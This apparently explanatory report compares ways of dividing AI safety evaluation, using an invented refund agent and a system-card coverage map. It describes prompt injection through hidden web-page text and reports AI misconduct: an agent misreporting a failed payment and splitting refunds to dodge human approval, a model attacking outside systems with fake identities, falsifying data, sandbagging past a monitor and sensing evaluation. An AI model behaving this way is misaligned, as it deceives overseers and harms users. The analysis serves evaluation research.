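# Dividing AI Safety Evaluation Among Governance, Threat and Behaviour Specialists: Gaps, Overlaps and Responsibility

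## What does it mean to evaluate one AI system through governance, threat and behaviour reviews?

An AI safety evaluation is an organised attempt to find out whether an AI system could cause harm and whether the people in charge of it have that harm under control. The evidence can be a test score, a log of past use, a policy document or a conversation with an engineer. *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (Bogen, 2025) points out that people use "audit", "red teaming", "evaluation" and "impact assessment" sometimes as synonyms and sometimes for very different activities, so a law can require one of them and get an exercise that looks rigorous but misses the real risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the terms more clearly. To evaluate is to measure or analyse the properties of a system or of the organisation behind it. To verify is to confirm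 that a specific claim is true. An assessment does either or both, and an audit is a systematic assessment by a qualified party that gives other people grounds to rely on the result.

Evaluating an AI system takes several kinds of knowledge, so different reviewers tend to divide the work. A governance review assesses the organisation's policies, who can make which decisions, how it handles incidents and whether it obeys the law. A threat review assesses what harm people could do with the system or to it. A behaviour review assesses what the system tends to do when nobody is attacking it, including under pressure. Each review is a lens, meaning a set of questions, methods and evidence that one kind of reviewer brings.

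In an invented example, an online shop uses an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions instead of only answering questions, to handle refunds. The shop rents a language model from an AI developer and connects it to a web browser, an email account and the payment system. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent reads the message, looks up the parcel on the courier's website, replies to the customer and refunds the customer's money. A human must approve any payment above $200.

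### Governance review

A governance reviewer hardly needs to interact with the agent. The reviewer would ask the shop who set the $200 limit, who can raise it, and who is alerted if the agent pays out ten times the usual sum on a Sunday night. They would also ask whether the shop could reconstruct a disputed refund six months later. Similarly, they would ask the model's developer who approved the release and on what evidence.

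Most of the answers come from documents such as release checklists, decision records and incident logs. Brundage and colleagues add interviews with staff across several departments, because the way people make decisions can differ from the written policy. This requires deep access to the organisation. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Large Language Models*, place governance audits at the top of their scale of access, where auditors have access to facilities, documents and personnel, usually under a non-disclosure agreement.

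The verdict is a judgement of adequacy with a list of weaknesses and occasionally a score. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives percentage scores to the documents in which AI developers commit to managing severe risks. Most developers score near zero on commitments to look for unidentified risks, because their frameworks concentrate on predefined categories such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. This finding is useful, but it concerns written commitments, and a shop with excellent documents could still have an agent that pays anyone who complains in capital letters.

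### Threat review

The threat reviewer assumes a hostile person and asks how far that person would get. A fraudster might use the agent to send convincing fake invoices from the shop's trusted email address. Or he might attack the agent itself, by building a false courier page with hidden text that instructs any AI reading it to send the refund to another account. (Specialists know this trick as prompt injection.)

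Red teamers gather evidence by attacking the AI system, as penetration testers do with computer networks. Brundage and colleagues value the penetration tester's habit of chaining together small weaknesses that would each pass a checklist. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, reported in August 2025 that developers doing such work usually assess what the model is capable of first, then the mitigations meant to contain it.

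That order affects what access a reviewer needs. If an attack fails while the filters are on, the reviewer cannot tell whether the model lacked the skill or a filter blocked the attempt, and an attacker may later find a way around the filter. Brundage and colleagues therefore include the ability to switch off the classifiers that block certain inputs and outputs, along with access to several versions of the model, in even the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

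A threat review might report that testers extracted money in 7 of 400 attempts. A result of 0 in 400 is harder to interpret. Mökander and colleagues note that a defender has to guard every vulnerability, while an attacker needs only one. Brundage and colleagues add that red-teaming results depend on the red team's skill. So "we could not break it" means little unless the reviewer also reports who tried, for how long and with what access.

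### Behaviour review

Now suppose every customer is honest. The agent emails a customer that the money is on its way, although the payment has failed. It splits a $300 refund into two of $150, and no human sees it. It demands compensation from the courier, though nobody asked it to. None of this involves an attacker, so a threat reviewer could spend a month on the system without looking for it.

Specialists distinguish between what a system can do when someone tries to get it to (its capability) and what it tends to do (its propensity). Brundage and colleagues report that outside assessors have concentrated on capability but increasingly examine propensity too, such as a model's tendency to deceive. Brundage and colleagues call this area of risk "unintended system behavior", which ranges from deleting critical files by mistake to resisting human oversight.

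A behaviour reviewer runs the agent through many realistic situations, including difficult ones (a long queue, a furious customer, a payment tool that keeps failing), and reads the transcripts. It helps to see the model's chain of thought, the intermediate text it produces before acting. To answer some questions, the reviewer needs access to the model's internal computations, especially to find out whether the model performs worse in tests than it could, which specialists call sandbagging. The reviewer also has to know that the tested version is the one the shop uses, and Brundage and colleagues propose statistical signatures that would let an auditor check this.

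The result is a rate under stated conditions. If the true rate of split payments were 1 in 100, 300 test runs would still contain none about one time in twenty, because 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05. A set of 300 runs with no split payments therefore makes a rate much above 1% unlikely, provided the test customers resemble the real ones, but establishes little more. At 2,000 refunds a day, a 1% rate would mean twenty split payments a day.

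The false courier page shows that the threat and behaviour reviews overlap. It belongs to the threat reviewer because it is an attack, but it works only because of the agent's behaviour, specifically its tendency to follow instructions from strangers.

### Other places to draw the lines

The work can be divided in other ways. In 2023, with models such as GPT-3 in mind, Mökander and colleagues divided it by layers of the supply chain.

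- Governance audits examine the companies that build language models. The auditor reviews the management of quality and risk, builds up a documentary trail of how the model came about, and maps who is responsible for what.
- Model audits examine the model after its initial training and before release. The authors suggest testing at least performance, robustness to unexpected input, truthfulness, and how easily someone could extract private training data. The auditor needs full access to the model but not to the company's internal processes.
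- Application audits examine a product built on the model. The auditor asks whether its purpose is legal and fits the model's intended uses, then follows its effects on people before and after launch. Access from the outside is typically enough.

The results of each audit inform the others. For the refund agent, the governance audit would establish which uses the developer allows, and the application auditor would check that paying out money is among them. If the model auditor found that the model handles instructions inside long documents badly, the application auditor would check whether the shop had accounted for that. Logs of wrong refunds would go back to the developer, who should revise the model and its published description. The governance auditor would then check that the developer has a way to take in such feedback. Mökander and colleagues hold that the audits give effective assurance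 only when someone coordinates them. They leave open who should carry out the audits and doubt that one organisation would have all the skills.

They also concede that the audits overlap and that one could draw the boundaries between them in several ways. Their example is training data, which a governance auditor may legitimately review because how a company collects its data is a question about the organisation. A model auditor often has to review the data too, because the model reproduces its biases.

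Brundage and colleagues also use three lenses, but only governance matches. The first lens covers models and systems, including filters and security safeguards. The second covers how much computing hardware a company has, how well the company protects that hardware and what it uses it for. Hardware matters because training runs and internal models use it even when the company has not announced them. Inconsistent hardware records may therefore be an auditor's first clue that the company has lost track of its own activities or is hiding some. The third lens, governance, also helps an auditor judge how far to trust everything else the company hands over.

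Their scheme treats threat and behaviour as kinds of risk, which an auditor examines through all three lenses. It lists four kinds: intentional misuse, unintended system behaviour, information security, and "emergent social phenomena" such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. A threat review covers misuse and information security, and a behaviour review covers unintended behaviour. Emotional dependence does not clearly belong to a governance, threat or behaviour review, because the user is not an attacker and each reply may look fine on its own.

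Under each scheme's definitions, the same questions about the refund agent land in different places:

| Question | Governance, threat or behaviour | Mökander and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who at the shop may raise the $200 limit? | Governance | Application audit, if anyone asks | Outside the audit |
| Who approved the model's release? | Governance | Governance audit | Governance |
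| Can a false web page trigger a payment? | Threat, partly behaviour | Model and application audits | Models and systems, for the developer's part |
| Does the agent split payments? | Behaviour | Application audit | Models and systems, for the developer's part |
| Is the developer running an unannounced model? | Governance | Governance audit | Computing hardware |

The first row matters most to the shop's accountant, but it is the row both published schemes cover worst. Mökander and colleagues considered governance audits for companies that build applications but decided against them, because these firms are so numerous and scattered that the audits would be hard to carry out. Brundage and colleagues deliberately leave out companies that merely deploy someone else's model, since a safer model benefits everything built on it. They expect other assessments to cover particular uses, which someone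 would still have to carry out.

Bogen, who founded a research group on AI governance at a civil society organisation, sorts assessments by scope and independence rather than by subject. Scope runs from open exploration down to a single metric. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025), the written version of her scheme, ties independence to matters such as whether the developer controls which systems and questions the inquiry includes, and what happens to the findings. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires an independent audit of one specified measure of bias. Bogen finds such an audit excellent for comparing companies but poor for discovering a form of discrimination nobody had thought of. Two threat reviews can differ more in scope and independence than a threat review and a behaviour review.

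### Producing facts and judging them

A further distinction applies to all three reviews. In a post on third-party risk assessment, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, separates fact generation, which produces new results, from evidence analysis, which judges what all the available results show. The tester who makes 400 attempts on the refund agent is generating facts. Someone who reads the tester's report, the behaviour transcripts and the shop's incident log, and then advises whether to raise the limit to $1,000, is analysing evidence.

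Shlegeris classifies tests for dangerous capabilities, penetration tests and experiments on whether models scheme against their users as fact generation, so that category includes both threat and behaviour reviews. He classifies ratings of how well companies manage risk as evidence analysis, along with an outside review of a developer's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. None of the real projects he lists under fact generation is a governance review. This fits the nature of governance work, although a good interviewer surely finds new facts too.

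He doubts that the same organisation should do both jobs, because he thinks the skills are plausibly very different. He also suspects that outsiders should produce only a small part of the relevant facts and the developer should report the rest, which would leave the analyst several steps away from any particular test. He finds it strange that papers on auditing, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, so often treat the two as one job. However, at their second level of assurance, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to repeat a sample of the developer's own tests to confirm that the developer ran them as described. An analyst who can never do this has to take the developer's facts on trust. But the analyst and tester don't need to share an employer for such spot checks, so the disagreement may be smaller than it looks.

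### Overlap and coverage gaps

When several reviewers share the evaluation of a system, they will examine some parts of it twice and others not at all. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has terms for the first problem. Its *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015) defines fragmentation as more than one agency working in the same broad area of need, where there is room to improve the service. Overlap means that agencies or programmes have similar goals, activities or beneficiaries. Duplication means that they do the same things or provide the same services to the same people.

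When three reviewers evaluate one refund agent, their work is fragmented if better coordination would improve the result. Their work overlaps if, for example, the threat reviewer attacks the agent with false courier pages while the behaviour reviewer studies which instructions it follows. If both run the same test suite on the same version of the agent, they duplicate each other's work. For AI reviews, overlap can be defined more simply as two or more reviewers examining the same hazard or claim.

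The guide states that GAO's definitions do not indicate whether an arrangement's effects are good or bad, and GAO's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) repeats that several agencies in one area may be appropriate when the task is large or complex. How much overlap one finds also depends on how one counts. In 2012, GAO counted 209 federal programmes for science and technology education in 13 agencies. A year later, a government committee using a different definition of a programme counted 252 in 11. Counting hazards poses the same problem, since all three reviewers share "fraud" when it is treated as one hazard but do not share most of the dozen narrower hazards it can be divided into.

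GAO's three terms do not cover needs that nobody serves. A coverage gap is a hazard or claim that no reviewer examined, or that each reviewer assumed another had examined. Overlapping reviews can still leave such gaps. In the 2026 report, GAO describes 13 federal agencies with overlapping efforts against consumer scams, but still has to recommend that someone produce a single estimate of how many people the scams affect.

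The refund agent could pass all three reviews despite such a gap. The governance reviewer finds the $200 limit in the shop's policy and is satisfied. The threat and behaviour reviewers work on a test copy of the agent with the limit switched on, and each assumes that a colleague has confirmed the setting on the live payment system. Nobody has tried a refund over $200 on the live system.

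## Who evaluates frontier AI systems today, and what does nobody evaluate?

Most public information about the safety of a new AI model comes from the company that built it. Developers of frontier systems, which Brundage and colleagues define as no more than a year behind the state of the art, usually publish a system card with each release. The card reports the developer's safety evaluations, often with results from outside organisations that had early access. Readers can use it to make a coverage map, a table showing which reviewers are responsible for each hazard or claim.

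OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is detailed enough to help answer this question. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 and classed it as its first model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability, which means roughly that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help.

### A coverage map of GPT-6 Astra

Five outside organisations contributed results to the card's sections on robustness, behaviour, monitoring and dangerous capabilities. Gray Swan, which builds automated tools for attacking AI systems, tested prompt injection. SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic biological risks, and Irregular, a security lab, tested the model's abilities in their fields. Apollo Research looked for strategic deception. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, examined the model's behaviour and some abilities that could help it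 escape monitoring.

In the table, "none" means that the card's section on the hazard reports no such test. Somebody may still have run one.

| Hazard or claim | OpenAI's own tests | Outside tests | Examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions hijack the agent | Automated attacks | Gray Swan | Twice |
| Ability to help make biological weapons | Eight current tests | SecureBio | Twice |
| Ability to help make chemical weapons | None; inferred from biology | None | Not directly |
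| Ability to break into real software | Benchmarks, expert-run trials | Irregular | Twice |
| Attacking systems outside its task | Planted bait, replayed coding tasks | AISI | Twice |
| Deception and sabotage | Several tests | Apollo, AISI | Three times |
| Evading monitors | Several tests | AISI, underlying skills only | Once, partly twice |
| Ability to speed up AI research | Five tests | None | Once |
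| Emotional dependence and self-harm | Simulated conversations | None | Once |
| Obeying messages from unknown agents | Simulated message board | None | Once |
| Contact between one user's own agents | None | None | No |

Some of the double coverage is plain duplication. OpenAI gave Astra 322 virology questions from SecureBio, on which human virologists had averaged 22%, and SecureBio ran what appears to be the same test. OpenAI reports a score of 55.8%, or 63.1% if refusals count as correct, since a model that refuses may well know the answer. SecureBio excludes refused questions and reports 57.8%. OpenAI's score would be about 60% under that rule, so the two results agree closely.

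SecureBio also tested how well the model could help someone evade biosecurity screening. One of Astra's answers was the first SecureBio had seen to earn full marks on both criteria, although SecureBio's expert reviewers were unsure whether the plan in it would work in practice.

OpenAI and Gray Swan tested prompt injection with different attacks and different measures. OpenAI's automated attacks failed 99.79% of the time. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its own competitions and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt succeeded as rarely as OpenAI's did, at least one of the 15 would succeed only about 3% of the time (1 − 0.9979^15 ≈ 0.03), so Gray Swan's attacks were probably harder to resist. A shop choosing a model for its refund agent would want both figures, because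 a fraudster can make repeated attempts with different false courier pages.

OpenAI and Irregular appear to disagree about how well Astra can break into real software. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but never broke into a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts watched it take over a hardened operating-system kernel within 12 hours. It also broke a browser after 29 hours, although that build turned out to lack some protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

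The test conditions may explain much of this, since OpenAI let Astra use the web and up to 64 subagents, while Irregular worked in sandboxes without public internet access. But the definition of "Critical" depends on hardened targets, and the published evidence that Astra can break them comes from OpenAI. Outsiders can't repeat the trials, because OpenAI is withholding the product names while some systems may remain unpatched. It is somewhat reassuring that OpenAI reached the more alarming conclusion, since it had little to gain from exaggerating.

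The more alarming result on whether Astra stays within its task came from outside OpenAI. In its own test, OpenAI gave its models the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted a second, forbidden target in the surrounding test equipment. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that target in 55.4% of cases at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never attacked it.

AISI built a simulation in which Astra faced a difficult cybersecurity challenge, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions outside the challenge. These included attacks on open-source projects, using fake identities to trick developers into accepting harmful code. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500 runs. Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that the environment was simulated, and AISI does not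 yet know how much this affected its behaviour.

OpenAI acknowledges that its own result covers only two planted services and can't establish that Astra would respect every boundary. Someone who saw only that test could easily conclude that the problem had gone away. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a seven-point summary published the same day, names none of the outside testers and omits AISI's result. It reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope. That may be true, but most readers will take it as a much broader claim.

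A further review can also add very little evidence. The map lists Apollo as having reviewed deception, but Apollo had only three days with a near-final version of Astra and could see the model's chain of thought on two of them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra's reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, given this awareness and the short testing period.

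### Hazards that only OpenAI tested

Some of OpenAI's tests would be hard for anyone else to run. To find out how much Astra could speed up AI research, OpenAI asked it to debug 41 of the company's failed experiments and write efficient code for the company's hardware. Astra solved 78% of the debugging tasks. OpenAI concluded that this was below its threshold for "High" capability in self-improvement. An outsider would need the company's internal code to check that conclusion.

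No such obstacle explains the row on emotional dependence. OpenAI runs long conversations with simulated, deliberately difficult users and measures the share of Astra's replies that comply with its policies. An outside group could run a similar test on the public product. It could also assess whether the policies are right, which OpenAI's metric does not test.

Monitoring is only partly evaluated. AISI measured abilities that would help a model evade a monitor. For example, Astra could solve competition mathematics problems without written reasoning at a level AISI estimates at 30.9 minutes of work, up from 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. But AISI could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent, and it makes no claim about whether the model evades monitors in practice.

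OpenAI did test that by instructing Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide the fact. A monitor reading only the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI writes that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably. The finding is unflattering to OpenAI's own product and bears on every capability score in the card, though Astra underperformed because OpenAI told it to.

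### Not tested, not published, or not known

A cell in a coverage map can be blank for several reasons. Sometimes the developer admits that it has no test. OpenAI noticed in internal trials that agents working for the same user in Codex, its coding tool, communicate with each other, and it acknowledges that none of its measurements capture this. It also uses its biology results as an indicator for chemical weapons, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. That is a reason to test biology first, but it does little to show that a model's skill in virology indicates how much it could help with a nerve agent.

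In other cases, the work exists but isn't public. OpenAI wrote an internal report on Astra's safeguards and published a summary that omits, among other things, details useful to attackers. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group used the full report to make a recommendation, and its leadership used it to decide that the safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI also developed detailed scenarios of biological attacks and showed them only to selected outsiders. Withholding this kind of work may be sensible, but a survey based on public documents will understate how much of it exists.

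Outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has checked some other claims. OpenAI describes strict controls on its own internal use of Astra, including encryption of model files, monitoring that alerts staff, and alignment tests that a model must pass before employees can use it. In that account, OpenAI names no outsider who confirmed them. Before the launch, OpenAI also wrote that, based on retrospective testing, its production safeguards would have prevented the July 2026 incident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An independent expert may or may not have examined that testing under a confidentiality agreement.

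A coverage map should record "no test", "test not published" and "unknown" separately because they call for different responses. An untested hazard needs a test, while an unpublished test may only need a trusted outsider to read it.

Such a map should also record when the assessment of one model relies on evidence about another. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic relies partly on its earlier judgement that a different model, Claude Fable 5, posed very low alignment risk. It found Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5 and free of new concerning alignment properties. This approach is efficient, but any hazard the reviewers missed in Fable 5 could also go unnoticed in the assessment of Opus 5.

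Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model released in two forms with different levels of safeguards. Fable is for general use and has extra protections in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A test of one form may reveal little about the other, so each cell in the map needs to list the version tested as well as the reviewer. This also applies to Astra, because Gray Swan attacked a version with safeguards on, while SecureBio measured biological capability with the protective classifiers off. Each choice suited the reviewer's question, but neither result can substitute for the other.

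### Who examines the organisation?

All five of Astra's outside testers did threat or behaviour reviews, which fits the wider pattern that Brundage and colleagues described at the start of 2026. They add that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. Developers usually grant deeper access under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor may publish.

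The four levels of assurance described by Brundage and colleagues suggest how far governance lags behind. They describe the lowest level as the peak of current practice. At the lower levels, assessors rely more on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. The second level, their near-term goal for the leading companies, examines risks across the company more holistically. The top two levels are not yet feasible. In this scheme, a thorough governance review by outsiders with inside access is still largely a goal.

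Other outsiders also rate companies' governance, but less directly. Ratings of developers' frontier safety frameworks cover only written commitments. According to Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), the Foundation Model Transparency Index checks developers' disclosures against 100 indicators spanning the supply chain. It covered 14 models and looked at risk evaluations only in broad terms, such as whether the developer had demonstrated a risk at all.

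Raters like these can establish that OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but they would need internal records and staff interviews to learn whether anyone in the group objected to Astra's release, or how long its members had to read the safeguards report. Outsiders who get inside access mostly use it to test models, while those who assess the company mostly work from what it publishes.

### Bias, energy, privacy and labour

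Reuel and colleagues conducted the largest survey of who evaluates what, although it concerns a different set of hazards. They examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 sources published after release, such as research papers and leaderboards. Of those 248 sources, 211 came entirely from third parties and 17 entirely from developers. In the other 20, a developer reported on its own models alongside other companies'. The study appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, but its searches ended in October 2025, so it covers none of the models above.

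The researchers looked for seven kinds of social impact:

- Bias and stereotypes, such as harmful associations with a group of people.
- Sensitive content, such as hate speech.
- Unequal performance for different groups of users.
- Environmental costs, including electricity and carbon emissions.
- Privacy, especially whether the model leaks personal information from its training data.
- Financial costs of training and running the model.
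- The working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content.

The study covers these because a developer has some control over them and can often assess them without knowing how customers will use the model. Wider effects such as inequality or loss of trust depend on deployment, so the study leaves them out.

Each report received a score from 0 to 3 on each dimension. A report that never mentions the subject gets 0, and a vague remark such as "we check for bias" gets 1. A concrete result with little explanation of the method gets 2. A report gets 3 if it gives enough detail for a reader to understand the result and put it in context. Two people independently scored a subset of 390 items, and a lead author settled their disagreements.

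Developers' reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for third-party evaluations. The gap held for all seven dimensions in a statistical model that accounted for differences between providers and countries. Depending on the dimension, the odds of a higher score were roughly 9 to 100 times as high for third-party evaluations as for developers' reports, although the estimate for labour is unreliable because the study found so little on that subject.

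These numbers probably overstate how well third parties report evaluations compared with developers. A developer's release report covers the whole model and gets a zero for each subject it omits. The researchers found third-party papers by searching for evaluations of particular subjects, and included only peer-reviewed papers. A paper about bias would not be expected to cover electricity use. The scores also measure only how fully a source reports an evaluation, and Reuel and colleagues say they did not judge the evaluation's quality. Still, the comparison suggests that a detailed account of bias in a well-known model is more likely to appear in independent research than in the developer's own report.

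Some developers report much more than others, and the same developer can be thorough on one subject and silent on the next. These are average scores for reports published at release:

| Developer | Bias | Sensitive content | Unequal performance | Environment | Privacy | Financial cost | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.13 | 1.27 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Meta | 1.50 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
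| DeepSeek | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.40 | 0.00 |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 1.29 | 1.18 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Mistral | 0.27 | 0.45 | 1.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

Reuel and colleagues also find that reporting has declined, particularly on the environment and bias. The average environmental score clearly fell, from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later. The decline for bias is less convincing, because the average fell from 1.00 in the third quarter of 2023 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 but then rose to 1.09 in the next quarter, the last in the data. That quarter includes only 11 models, so it is hard to know whether the rise means anything.

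To find out why developers report so little, the researchers interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers in September 2025. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Another called the environment a touchy subject and said companies stay silent about it to avoid looking bad. A third said toxic content gets more attention because companies already treat it as a risk to their reputation. Others mentioned shortages of staff and good methods. Ten interviews are too few to establish how common these motives are, and the sample includes few people from smaller organisations or poorer countries. But developers used to report environmental figures and then stopped, which suggests that lack of know-how is only part of the explanation.

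Third parties mostly evaluate popular models, especially American ones and then Chinese ones, so a model with few users may get no independent scrutiny. The study by Reuel and colleagues also doesn't measure how well third parties cover the hazards in Astra's map. It excluded reports by AISI, Apollo and similar evaluators because they concern other subjects, such as biosecurity. Its finding that third parties tend to be more thorough than developers therefore can't be applied to dangerous capabilities, where the outside evaluators in Astra's case had limited time and depended on OpenAI for access.

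Outside evaluators depend on the developer to disclose some facts, because only the developer can say authoritatively where its training data came from, how much computing power it used, what the model cost, or how many people in which countries labelled the data. Even the developer may not know the full environmental impact of its energy use, which depends on where the data centre is. One interviewee complained that some computing providers won't reveal the zip code.

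The working conditions of data workers and moderators are the closest thing to a hazard that nobody evaluates. Only 15 of the developers' 186 release reports (8%) mentioned them, and third-party research was largely absent too. A year after the study, OpenAI wrote in its account of Astra's training data that the datasets were diverse and that it had filtered them, partly to reduce personal information, but it did not mention who labelled them.

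## What are the arguments for and against dividing the work?

Five outside organisations each tested part of GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI combined their findings and decided to release the model. Most people who write about AI assessment do not want a single reviewer to do everything, but they disagree about how finely to divide the work and whether anyone outside the company should combine the findings.

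### The case for specialists

No single body knows enough to do the whole job. A reviewer judging a test of whether a model could help make a biological weapon has to know whether the questions measure that ability or just general knowledge of microbiology. Cyber reviewers face a similar problem with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden string of text. These can measure puzzle-solving more than skill at real attacks. The Frontier Model Forum gives both examples and reports that few people combine such knowledge with a deep technical understanding of AI. It adds that attackers might get past a filter by writing a chemical compound in an alternative notation. A tester who knew no chemistry would be unlikely to think of that.

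Governments have the same shortage. Regulators can require an evaluation, but *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that they rarely have the expertise to design its criteria. The paper promotes a method to fill that gap, which is a motive to stress it, but Brundage and colleagues also doubt that most governments can build and keep enough expertise. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes extending specialisation beyond weapons and hacking, so that a body designated as competent in both AI and education would evaluate an AI tutor.

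The work therefore takes several kinds of people, but they could all work for one organisation. Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors will often have to subcontract in the near to medium term because the range of skills is so wide. Dividing the work among specialists also creates a need for someone who can review the complete reasoning from test results to a conclusion about safety. According to the Forum, this reviewer needs knowledge of the field, experience with structured safety arguments and the ability to see weaknesses in the system as a whole. Such a person may be as hard to find as a virologist who understands language models.

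Buck Shlegeris would have different organisations, as well as different people, test AI systems and judge the evidence, because he thinks the two tasks take different skills. He doubts it would be particularly useful for penetration testers to work at the organisation that makes the overall assessment. He holds this view tentatively, and his own list of projects includes work by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which may be a counterexample. METR tests for dangerous capabilities, has reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, and has produced a Frontier Risk Report that he classifies as both kinds of work.

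The best reason to keep testers and analysts close is that documents describe how a system should work. The Forum points out that a reviewer who only reads them has a limited view of how safeguards perform in practice, and that reviewing a test's method won't reveal a bug in the code that ran it. A penetration tester sitting nearby might mention that the documented login check fails whenever the server is busy. But the tester could also put this in a good written report, so this objection to Shlegeris depends on how much such reports leave out.

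Splitting the work can also protect secrets, because a reviewer who leaks can reveal only the part they saw. An auditor may want to see the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), its security arrangements and detailed scenarios of biological attacks, and a company will hesitate to show all of that to one outsider. Brundage and colleagues point to compartmentalised audits in other industries, where different auditors assess different parts of an operation. They also mention the "clean teams" in company mergers, whose members see confidential material but stay out of decisions where it would create a conflict of interest.

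However, the same compartments stop reviewers from combining what they know. For example, one reviewer might learn that the refund agent can edit the shop's staff directory, while another learns that the payment system accepts approvals from anyone listed there. Neither fact is very alarming alone, but together they mean the agent could approve its own refunds.

A coordinator might not notice either, because specialists who see confidential material often report conclusions without the facts behind them. Shlegeris calls this "evidence-laundering", though not as a criticism. A coordinator who receives five assurances of this kind cannot check whether the underlying facts fit together. More reviewers also mean more places where a model runs with lowered safeguards, and OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside testing partners had seen models act beyond the intended limits of a test.

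Another argument is that developers would find it harder to influence several independent bodies than one. Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) made this case in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, when the field was tiny. They listed six outside evaluators, credited only the RAND Corporation with a strong record of objective research, and warned that the others evaluating frontier AI risks had strong ties to the developers. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision, partly to keep any one institution from holding too much power over AI oversight.

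How much extra reviewers protect against capture depends on whether they examine the same hazard. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of capturing each reviewer, independently of the others. If three reviewers all examine the same hazard, the developer has a 0.1% chance of capturing all three. If each examines a different hazard, it has about a 27% chance of capturing at least one (1 − 0.9^3), and nobody else would be checking that reviewer's hazard. If a single reviewer covers all three hazards, there is a 10% chance that none of them gets an independent check. Dividing the work therefore makes total failure less likely but partial failure more likely, so the risk of capture is a better argument for overlap than for division.

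A larger market can also work in the developer's favour. Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn that companies may shop around for the most lenient evaluator. If the law accepts a pass from any accredited body, the lenient ones will attract the most customers. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) add in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that many assessors are small and can come to depend on one AI company for money.

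Size doesn't solve this problem, though. Koivula and Tlaie themselves cite the warning of Arthur Andersen, a very large accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it. In October 2026, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* described a more recent case. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

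Specialists can also work at the same time, which matters when a release is weeks away. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes how government institutes did this in a joint exercise in February 2025. Singapore led the multilingual tests and ran all of them. Japan translated the test data into ten languages and ran its own tests, and Australia ran tests in Mandarin. The UK led the cybersecurity part, and France contributed a benchmark to it.

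The disadvantage is that reviewers who work at the same time can't learn much from each other's results. If the behaviour reviewer discovers on Friday that the refund agent obeys any message marked "urgent", a threat reviewer who finished on Thursday will have had no chance to exploit it. Working in sequence would solve this but take longer. Brundage and colleagues expect even their lightest audit to take at least a few weeks, while Apollo had three days with a near-final version of Astra.

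### The case against

An audit can be right about everything it examined and still be wrong about the company's overall risk. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen:

- The auditor examines the best-behaved system. A developer has many versions of its models, and an internal tool may have broader permissions than the public product.
- The system changes after the test, or differs from the tested copy. The same model can become riskier when someone connects a new tool or relaxes a filter.
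- Safe components combine into something unsafe. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still contribute to harm as part of an agent that chains many actions together. The opposite can also happen, because strong controls can keep a worrying model safe.
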